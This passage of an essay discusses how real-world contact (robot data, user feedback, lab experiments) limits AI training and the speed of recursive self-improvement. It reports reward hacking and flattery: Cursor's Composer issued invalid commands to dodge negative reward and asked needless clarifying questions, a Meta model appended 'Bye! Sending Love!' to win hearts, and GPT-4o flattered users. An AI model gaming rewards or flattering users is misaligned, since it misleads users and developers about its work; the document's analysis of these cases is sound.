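where S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and T the number from the stand-in for reality. Doubling S reduces the error by 18%, and doubling T reduces it by 33%. A developer with 50 "real" demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones could therefore get about the same benefit from 50 more of the first kind or 6,300 more of the second. Since software generates the simulated ones automatically, they may still be cheaper. But the robot's success rate eventually stopped rising as S grew, and only more data from the stand-in raised the ceiling.

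Success improved by 15.5% when the simulator's physics were made to match the stand-in's, but fell slightly when the simulator was made to look like the stand-in. Pushing a block takes different movements under different physics, so the network did better when it could see which world it was in. Wei and colleagues confirmed this by labeling each world for the network, which restored the lost performance. The network relied mostly on data from the world it was acting in, and used data from the other world for situations that this data didn't cover.

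### Levine's argument for real data

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley and co-founder of the start-up Physical Intelligence, thinks simulation can't be the foundation of a general-purpose robot. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a system can use experience it creates for itself to rehearse and consider alternatives, but not to learn more about the world. The data processing inequality sets this limit.

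Patel asked why robots couldn't learn in a simulator, as pilots do. Levine answered that pilots know the simulator is practice for flying a real aircraft full of passengers, and they pay attention to what will matter there. A model trained in a simulator learns to master the simulator, and Levine compared it to someone who has become very good at a flying video game and then has to fly a real aircraft.

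In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine extends the argument to other substitutes for robot data, such as videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. As a model improves, it gets better at distinguishing the substitute from the real thing, so it is less likely to apply what it learned from one to the other. Developers can hide the differences, but this deprives the model of information it could use. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to real data. He told Patel that language models make good use of synthetic data because they have already learned from a lot of real data.

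The block-pushing experiment supports half of this argument. The best networks learned to distinguish simulation from reality, as Levine predicted, but they still benefited from the simulated data, and they did worse when they couldn't distinguish the two. A model that can distinguish them can learn how blocks behave in a simulator without predicting that real blocks will behave identically.

One reader of Levine's essay objected that the best way to practice a task is obviously to do it, and that the useful question is how much of that practice a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, can develop most of her skill through drills and then adapt to real opponents. Levine replied that many readers had said the answer was obvious, but about half of them thought his argument was obviously wrong.

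### A robot that trained only in simulation

The best reply to Levine comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes MolmoBot, a system that learned to handle objects from 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and no real robot data. Scripted programs produced the demonstrations by planning a grasp, trying it and retrying when it failed. The researchers randomised the simulation's lighting, textures, friction and cameras.

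In tests with a real robot arm, which had to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in four different rooms, MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%. According to Understanding AI, MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations amounted to 5,704 hours, so its higher success rate didn't come from having more data.

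This comparison overstates the benefit of simulated data. The researchers also trained a copy of π0, an older Physical Intelligence network, on their simulated data. It succeeded 46.5% of the time, or about nine more times in 120 attempts than π0.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The rest of MolmoBot's advantage came from its different network. MolmoBot's training also focused mainly on the kind of task in the test, while Physical Intelligence builds its models for a much wider range of work. Even so, simulated data alone roughly matched a large collection of real data at picking things up and putting them down, which is a better result than one would expect from Levine's argument.

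MolmoBot also had indirect contact with the real world, because its network began as a model trained on ordinary pictures and text. The researchers froze the part that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to the simulator's artificial look. Adding more kinds of objects to the training data helped in simulated tests, but in real tests the gains soon stopped. Adding more rooms made little difference in either. This may be because the model had already learned from pictures what cups and kitchens look like, and needed simulation mainly to learn reaching and gripping.

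A mobile robot trained in the same way did worse with doors. It grasped a real door handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, although hardware faults contributed to the failures. In simulation, the specialist door-opening network succeeded 77.7% of the time. The researchers didn't attempt cloth or liquids, and they acknowledge that reliable use may require data from the place where the robot will work.

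Simulation may be more widely useful for testing robots than for training them. Wei and colleagues were limited to about 800 trials on the real robot but ran more than 40,000 in simulation. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), from the same institute, reports that robots' results in its simulated tests correlate strongly with their results in real ones. The scores can still differ a great deal. π0.5 averaged only 10% in MolmoBot's simulated tests, far below its score on the real arm. The tasks weren't identical, but a system that has learned from real cameras may do badly in a simulator for much the same reason that a system trained in a simulator does badly in the real world.

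### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes, but no comparable archive exists for robots. The largest public dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours of demonstrations, about as many hours as one person works in two years. Private collections, such as π0.5's 10,000 hours, are larger but still small compared with what language models learn from. Levine estimated that Physical Intelligence had 10 to 100 times less data than developers use to train models on text and images together.

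Most robot data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while it records its movements and what its cameras see. Every hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and Construction Physics reports that only part of what operators record is useful. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so they are clumsy at delicate work. Some companies instead record people doing tasks with their own hands. In May 2026, a start-up called Shift offered to clean New Yorkers' apartments for free, with cleaners who wore cameras on their caps. Such recordings are cheaper, but a human hand differs from a robot's gripper, and video doesn't record how hard the fingers press.

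Real demonstrations have taught robots to handle cloth, which simulators represent badly. One of Physical Intelligence's laundry-folding robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts and, when the second got in the way, threw it back into the bin. Sergey Levine's team at the company hadn't expected this, and found that the robot did it every time this happened.

The cheapest real data would come from robots already doing paid work. A thousand working robots would record more than 3,500 hours of data in four hours. Better data would improve the robots, more customers would buy them, and the new robots would record still more. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Understanding AI that this cycle has a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot must be useful before anyone will give it a job, and making it useful takes a lot of data. Pathak hopes that varied simulation can get robots to that point.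 Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation.

Physical Intelligence has begun a small version of the cycle by putting a robot to work in a chocolate factory and using the data to improve its model. Most robots still learn mainly by copying demonstrations, as Levine notes in *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, but a robot that only copies can't learn from its own mistakes. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, his colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg describe using reinforcement learning on the robots' own experience to get beyond imitation. Google tried a purer version of this around 2016, with a room full of robot arms that practised picking things up and got a reward whenever they succeeded.

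The data robots collect at work is repetitive. A robot that packs chocolates all day records the same few movements thousands of times. Training on this data can make it faster and more reliable at packing chocolates, but teaches it little about handling shirts.

Factories may still be where robots first become useful enough to start the cycle of deployment and improvement. Suppose a robot tries to pack 500 parts in a shift and fails once in every 25 attempts. It will fail about 20 times, so someone has to stay nearby, but developers can learn what to fix from each failure.

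### Waymo

Self-driving cars are the longest-running test of how simulation and real experience work together. By 2019 Waymo had driven 10 million miles on real roads and 10 billion in simulation, or a thousand simulated miles for every real one. By 2021 it had doubled both totals, and its simulated miles came to about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime.

In the essay that made the rocket comparison, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI accepted that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. But he doubted that simulation could make the cars superhuman, because they had trouble with unusual traffic and with following directions from police officers. Simulating an officer accurately would require simulating what the officer is thinking. Waymo's simulator has to use simplified people, who sometimes behave differently from real ones.

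Lee wrote this before Waymo carried passengers on freeways, so his list of weaknesses may be out of date. His point about the officer doesn't depend on how well the cars drive now, because it is about what the simulator leaves out.

Waymo's low crash rate can't show how much simulation helped, because its cars learned from both real and simulated miles. A fair test would compare them with a second fleet that had driven the same real miles without any simulated practice.

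Mistakes can also spread further in a fleet than among the same number of human drivers, because cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same place, such as misreading a road closure, until somebody stops them.

### Rare events and learned world models

Even a very long driving record contains few examples of a rare event. If something happens once in 10 million miles on average, Waymo's first 20 million real miles should include it about twice, and a record of 270 million miles would include it about 27 times. For rarer events, even the longer record may contain no example at all. If an event happens on average once every d million miles, independently of earlier ones, the chance that it never appears in 270 million miles is

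e^(−270/d)

| Average distance between events | Expected number in 270 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 27 | Almost zero |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | 7% |
| 270 million miles | 1 | 37% |
| 1 billion miles | 0.27 | 76% |

Even with 27 examples of an event, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from once in 7 million miles to once in 15 million. The examples also cover few combinations of circumstances. If the event is police cars blocking a road, perhaps five of the 27 happened in rain, and none happened on a freeway at night in rain.

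A learned world model can fill in some of these combinations. Developers train it to predict what a car's cameras and other sensors will record next, given what they have just recorded and how the car steers and brakes. The model learns from recordings how rain behaves and how drivers slow down near cones, so developers don't have to write equations for either. An engineer can then take a recording of a real closure, change a detail such as the weather or the car's speed, and have the model generate what follows. With five kinds of weather, four kinds of lighting and 50 arrangements of cones, the 27 recordings become 27,000 practice situations.

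Simulating rare driving scenes can work because most of their elements are common. A model trained on millions of miles of driving in rain and darkness can probably generate a road closure on a wet night, even if its training data doesn't include one. General video can add events that no car in the fleet has recorded, such as a flooded tunnel.

But the 27,000 variants are still based on only 27 real closures. Suppose that in all 27 the cars stopped when they saw the police. The model then has no evidence of what officers do when a driverless car tries to squeeze past, so it will generate something plausible that may be wrong. The driving software could learn a manoeuvre that works only with simulated officers. The variants also don't show how often such closures happen, so they can't show how much the software should practise for them.

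Maddukuri and colleagues suggest using world models to generate robot training data for cloth and liquids, which conventional simulators handle poorly. A model could learn from videos how a shirt folds without anyone having to calculate 7,500 positions. Grip would be harder to learn, because cameras don't record force directly. Levine thinks a good learned model is probably the most powerful source of synthetic experience, since it may capture more fine detail than any programmer could write down. But he points out that the model learned that detail from real-world experience.

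## What users and real experiments teach that simulations do not

A company with a popular chatbot or coding tool gets real-world experience from its customers, who try the system on their own work and react to the results, whereas a robot maker has to pay for almost every hour of experience it collects. Narayanan argues in *AI as Normal Technology* that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to "learn by doing", with each round of adoption contributing to the next round of innovation.

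### From a complaint to a new model

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that miscounts days around 29 February. The product logs the session, including the request, the files the agent opened and the edit it made. It also records a signal, which is an event that suggests how well the work went, such as the programmer keeping the edit or complaining. For a shopping agent the signal might be a sale, and for a chemistry agent it might be a test result.

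The developer then filters out mistaken complaints and private sessions and uses the remaining records to update the model. If the new version passes the developer's checks, customers receive it and produce the next batch of records.

The same complaint can enter training in three ways.

| Use of the record | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated task | Rebuilds the faulty code and writes tests for it | Leaves out whatever the developer didn't understand |
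| Reward model | Trains a model to predict complaints, then uses it as a verifier | Training can exploit the predictor's mistakes |
| Direct training | Makes the rejected edit less likely | Needs a great many recent reactions |

DeepSeek rebuilt failed sessions as simulated tasks when it trained V4.1-Flash. A model can attempt a task built from a single failure thousands of times, and the tests can be stricter than the customer was. A reward model captures part of the customer's opinion and can be used to score answers that no customer has seen. Training directly on customers' reactions avoids errors from a simulator or reward model, but it uses each reaction only briefly.

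### Cursor's live training

Cursor trains two of its models directly on what programmers do. Its autocomplete model, Tab, suggests the next change to the code, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

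0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, so data from earlier versions soon loses its value. In September 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At 400 million requests a day, this works out to 25 to 33 million requests per update.

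The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly change (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. The model could not have learned to hold these back through tests of whether code runs, because an unwanted suggestion may be good code.

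In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments have worked very well, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for new faults. The cycle takes about five hours.

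In a live comparison, the method slightly improved Composer 1.5, which had already learned to program by other means. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor still trained its models in simulation, and generated more complex environments for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. It also worked on how the model communicates and how much effort the model puts into a task, which matter to users but which existing benchmarks measure poorly.

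Live training also produced reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, and so avoided the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier for a model in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't done, while a simulator records a higher score. The example of the clarifying questions supports this only in part, because it was Cursor's engineers who caught the problem, by monitoring how often Composer edited code. They then changed the reward, which had been counting users' reactions in a way that encouraged the behaviour.

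### What people write back

Few people rate a chatbot's answers, but many reply to them, often with feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a correction or a missing detail. That share was 83% among messages after the fifth in a conversation. Only 1.25% of all messages expressed approval.

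Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on such replies without a rating or a reward model. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers that yes, water is wet, and the user complains. The researchers show the same model the complaint and calculate how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for a word is

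log(probability given the complaint) − log(original probability)

If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 50% to 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in that position. The probability of "yes" hardly changes, so its signal is close to zero. One short complaint therefore shows which part of an answer was wrong, unlike a single reward for the whole answer.

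Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 14,000 real conversations. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on a chat benchmark but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The conversations were with older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the training could not use users' reactions to Qwen3's own mistakes.

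Jin and colleagues instead had a small Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. An AI judge compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers, taking account of what each user seemed to like. The Llama model won 31.3% of the comparisons before training and 54.9% afterwards. It reached 47.3% when trained on rewrites made without the feedback, so about two-thirds of the gain came from practising on real requests and the rest from the users' criticism. Training on conversations with 1,268 users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

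Their method depended on filtering. When they kept every rewrite, the gain shrank from more than 20 points to 2.5. Praise needs particular care. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that some of it came from people who had persuaded a model to help with a harmful request. They also found that using the content of complaints helped models with short questions but not with long, complex ones.

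Filtering can remove the best evidence along with the worst. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) first set aside slightly more than half of the complaints because they reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. They then had two models revise answers with and without the remaining feedback.

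| Model revising the answer | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge decided whether each revision had fixed the problem, but its decisions on these real conversations agreed only weakly with people's. The judge was much more reliable on errors the researchers had planted, and feedback helped both models on those errors too.

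Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked the judge to compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that revision in just 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. A developer that uses an AI judge to filter customer complaints may therefore discard those that would most improve its models, because the judge misses problems that customers noticed.

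### Approval and benefit

A user's approval is easy to record, but the user may give it before knowing whether the answer was any good. In Silver and Sutton's terms, a thumbs-up for a cake recipe is a grounded reward only if it is given after someone has eaten the cake.

Even in programming, user approval can favour the wrong behaviour. GitHub designed the first version of its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximise the share of suggestions that users accepted. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

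Meta tested the effect of user approval on its chatbot, Meta AI, where users can put a heart on a message. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would do this. Although only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, the reward model's scores closely tracked changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95.

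The researchers then trained a Llama model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. A version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them in a live test, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. Both versions became more cheerful but scored lower for helpfulness and safety, and the one that got more hearts lost more helpfulness. When trained too strongly to earn hearts, models began to add "Bye! Sending Love!" to their answers. People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so a model could get hearts by saying goodbye.

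The reward model was good at its job in these tests. It predicted approval accurately, and approval was the wrong thing to maximise.

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

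The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect flattery, because training had already rewarded the model for being liked.

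By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User ratings had helped cause the problem, but wider use also exposed it much faster than OpenAI's own tests had. The company added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block future releases over such doubts even when the measurements looked good.

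### Slow outcomes and private records

To avoid teaching a model to flatter users, a developer could reward it for the eventual outcome, such as whether a customer renews a subscription a year later. But that customer may have had 500 conversations by then, and one renewal gives very little information about any of them.

Suppose 80% of customers renew, and a better style of answer raises the rate to 80.1%. To distinguish that change from chance with ordinary statistical confidence, a developer would need about 1.3 million customers in each of two groups. If the better style raised the share of suggestions that users accept from 25% to 30%, about 640 suggestions in each group would be enough. Developers therefore have a strong reason to train on what happens soon after an answer.

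Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to return to Meta AI in their second week. They caution that long-term signals such as returning are much harder to predict from a model's responses. The link between hearts and returning could also arise because people who already like a chatbot are more likely to do both. People may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so even a long-term signal may not show that the chatbot benefits them.

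Longer tasks will change the evidence developers receive. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users would then react less often, but their reactions would be clearer because they would be judging finished work.

Privacy limits the supply further. Business customers usually buy AI services on terms that stop the provider from training on their data. The records that could most help an agent learn about law, medicine or finance are therefore among the hardest to use. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, since other details in a contract or medical history can identify someone.

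Researchers outside the large companies have even less user data. WildChat collected its conversations by offering free access to GPT models in exchange for the logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi note that logs for newer models are scarce, so researchers who study user feedback are often looking at reactions to mistakes that current models no longer make. Developers can ask for volunteers, as DeepSeek did, but volunteers may not use a model as ordinary customers would.

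### Laboratories run by AI

Users can report what they want and whether a system helped them, but not whether an untested alloy will crack. Several companies are building laboratories in which AI systems choose experiments, robots carry them out, and the results go back into training.

Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, founded Periodic Labs with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials research at DeepMind. The company's launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" for science. The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* explains that the company intends to use experimental results as the reward in reinforcement learning. Its main goal is a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance at high temperatures.

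Fedus thinks AI lacks measurements because the published record of materials science is so poor. In an interview described in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he says that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, and that papers omit important details and rarely report failures. Suppose 20 laboratories try a recipe and it works in two. If only those two publish, a model that reads every paper finds two successes and no failures, and it cannot recover the other 18 results by reasoning about the papers.

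Simulation helps Periodic narrow down the candidates. A system can learn from papers, run physical calculations and list the arrangements of atoms that look stable. Fedus argues that this process will usually leave several possible explanations, and that choosing between them requires an experiment. The company therefore records each experiment's aim, method and result. Its scientists disliked wearing cameras in the laboratory, so it switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

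In September 2026 Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, which it trained on data from its own laboratory. Neon interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, which scientists use to work out how the atoms in a material are arranged. Neon outscored GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

Neon also complicates the claim that measurement is the scarce input. Measurements were scarce in the published record, but soon after Periodic's scientists set up a small laboratory, they had more data from its robots than they could interpret. The shortage was then of people who could make sense of the data, and an AI system can help with that.

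There are still far more possible materials than robots can test. *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a New York company whose software screens billions of compositions and whose laboratory can make and measure more than 25 alloys a day. At 25 a day, testing one billion would take about 110,000 years. The laboratory's results are therefore valuable mainly if they improve predictions for alloys it hasn't tested.

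Computer screening also doesn't test whether anyone can make the material. The start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models to find substances that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. In its *Material Discovery Bench*, the models found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run that calculations predicted would be stable. Only one of these materials had a plausible recipe, and the company is still trying to validate the discoveries in its laboratory. The models all predate GPT-6, so newer ones may do better.

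Poorly defined questions are another obstacle, and more measurements alone would not define them. Fernholz, in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, reports that the same company let AI agents work for several days on each of five open problems in materials science, but they made little progress. Its co-founder Advaith Sridhar told him that such problems are harder to specify than mathematical ones, which have a clear yes-or-no answer.

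Chemistry has produced a clearer success. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project on Chan–Lam coupling. Drug chemists use this reaction to join two molecules with the help of copper, but one version often gives poor yields. GPT-5.4 chose to study this version and proposed that a group of mild oxidants would help. Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, turned the idea into experiments and ran 10,080 reactions in an automated laboratory. GPT-5.4 then analysed the results and proposed a second round.

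The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yields improved for 88% of the tested ingredients of one type and 83% of those of the other. GPT-5.4 had predicted the general effect, but the experiments showed how large it was and which ingredients didn't benefit.

Maria's reactions took place in droplets, where yields tend to be lower than in larger flasks. The droplets were thus a kind of simulation too, though one made of real chemicals. Human chemists repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got higher yields in 11. People also wrote the prompts, approved the experiments and corrected some procedures. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes a similar role for students, who are on call for the robots in laboratories that work around the clock on subjects from batteries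 to cancer therapies.

### An enzyme found in a database

AI systems can also make discoveries from measurements taken for other reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that the new system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

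As with Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, people had already collected the evidence, in this case by gathering the organisms and reading their DNA. A computer can compare the new sequences with those of known enzymes and suggest what the new enzymes do. Someone then has to test the enzymes in a test tube or a living cell to find out whether the suggestion is right.

### What only contact supplies

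An experiment that establishes a new fact may have to happen only once. After someone has measured what an enzyme does, any later simulator can include the result. But when conditions change, developers need new data. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A simulator built from the previous year's conversations would have included too few of these users, even if it copied the others accurately.

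People also react to the system itself. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know a model learns from it. Someone who trusts an agent may give it a longer task and check the result less carefully. Reactions to an old model are evidence of how people will treat its successor, but the successor's abilities may change what people ask for and what they overlook.

Some failures are so rare or so strange that nobody thinks to simulate them. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 realistic conversations has only about a 1% chance of including it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. If each had just one conversation in the first week, about 500 would encounter the fault. The developer would learn of it only if some of those people noticed it and said so.

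## How the need for real-world contact affects the speed of self-improvement

Suppose an AI company takes 100 days to develop each new version of its model. For 30 of those days it can only wait, perhaps for customers to try the last version or for a laboratory to finish a test. If AI makes all the other work a hundred times as fast, the 70 days of work shrink to 0.7 days, but the company still waits 30 days. Each version now takes 30.7 days, so progress is only about three times as fast.

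In general, if a share w of each development cycle must wait on the world and the rest runs s times as fast, the whole cycle runs

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times as fast. Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

| Share spent waiting (w) | Rest runs 10 times as fast | Rest runs 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
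| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement depend heavily on w, the share of the research cycle spent waiting for real-world results. If w is 30%, making AI researchers 100 times as fast as they were originally, instead of 10 times, raises the overall speed-up only from about 2.7 to 3.3. If w is 1%, the same improvement raises it from about 9 to 50.

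A company can reduce w by collecting customers' reactions to one version while it trains the next, so that the wait delays nothing. Its researchers can also run fewer, better-chosen experiments. In the example, cutting the wait from 30 days to 15 would raise the speed-up from about 3 to 6.

### The software-only scenario

The case for a small w is that AI research consists mostly of programming and computer experiments. A researcher can test on a computer whether a new training method reduces a model's errors, without needing customers or chemical reactions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025, relies on this argument. In the scenario, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, AI agents fully automate programming and AI research by 2027, then design a series of increasingly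 intelligent successors.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives an equation that economists use for this kind of feedback:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and E is the amount of research effort. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

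In the software-only scenario, the number of chips stays fixed, but software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on them, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3. Each doubling then takes 19% less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into 5.3 years. Researchers who apply the equation to AI treat this infinity as the point where the equation stops being valid, not as a prediction. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last and progress slows down.

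In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add two more parameters: the initial speed-up from full automation, and how far software can improve before it reaches the limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of recent progress into one year.

Other models include the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research, where progress in one helps the others and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough.

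Other loops may be more likely than the software loop to keep accelerating, however. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance at about 50% for the software loop by itself, about 65% for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and about 80% for one in which AI expands chip production. The two chip loops need factories, so they would have a much larger w.

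### A year of measurements at Anthropic

Some evidence about w comes from the research group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast.

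The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive on average. If s is 12 and the overall speed-up is 1.7, the formula gives w = 55%. METR regarded these estimates as very weak evidence, and if s were really 3, w would be 38%. Either way, a large part of the cycle seems to have gained little from AI. That part probably includes computer experiments and human decisions as well as contact with customers, and more automation could shrink it.

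METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

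### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

Better judgement about which experiments to run would reduce the time that AI researchers spend waiting for results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight AI research tasks. The one published sample task, which is not part of the test, provides about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and the researcher has to choose 500 million for training a small language model. The score is the model's average error across the languages, so the researcher must decide, for example, how often to repeat the 12 million tokens of Zulu.

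The model being tested described each experiment in words. A second AI model, the same one in every run, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each run could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

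Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts' attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4. If all the waiting in the 100-day example were for computer experiments, this efficiency would cut the waiting from 30 days to 13 and raise the overall speed-up from about 3 to 7. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the faster rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

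The same study also measured the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, and found no such acceleration. Quality doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models are therefore getting much faster at matching experts, but the best results they can reach are improving more slowly. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component new to the research literature. The experts didn't invent anything new in their 40 hours either, so this is weak evidence that people are more original.

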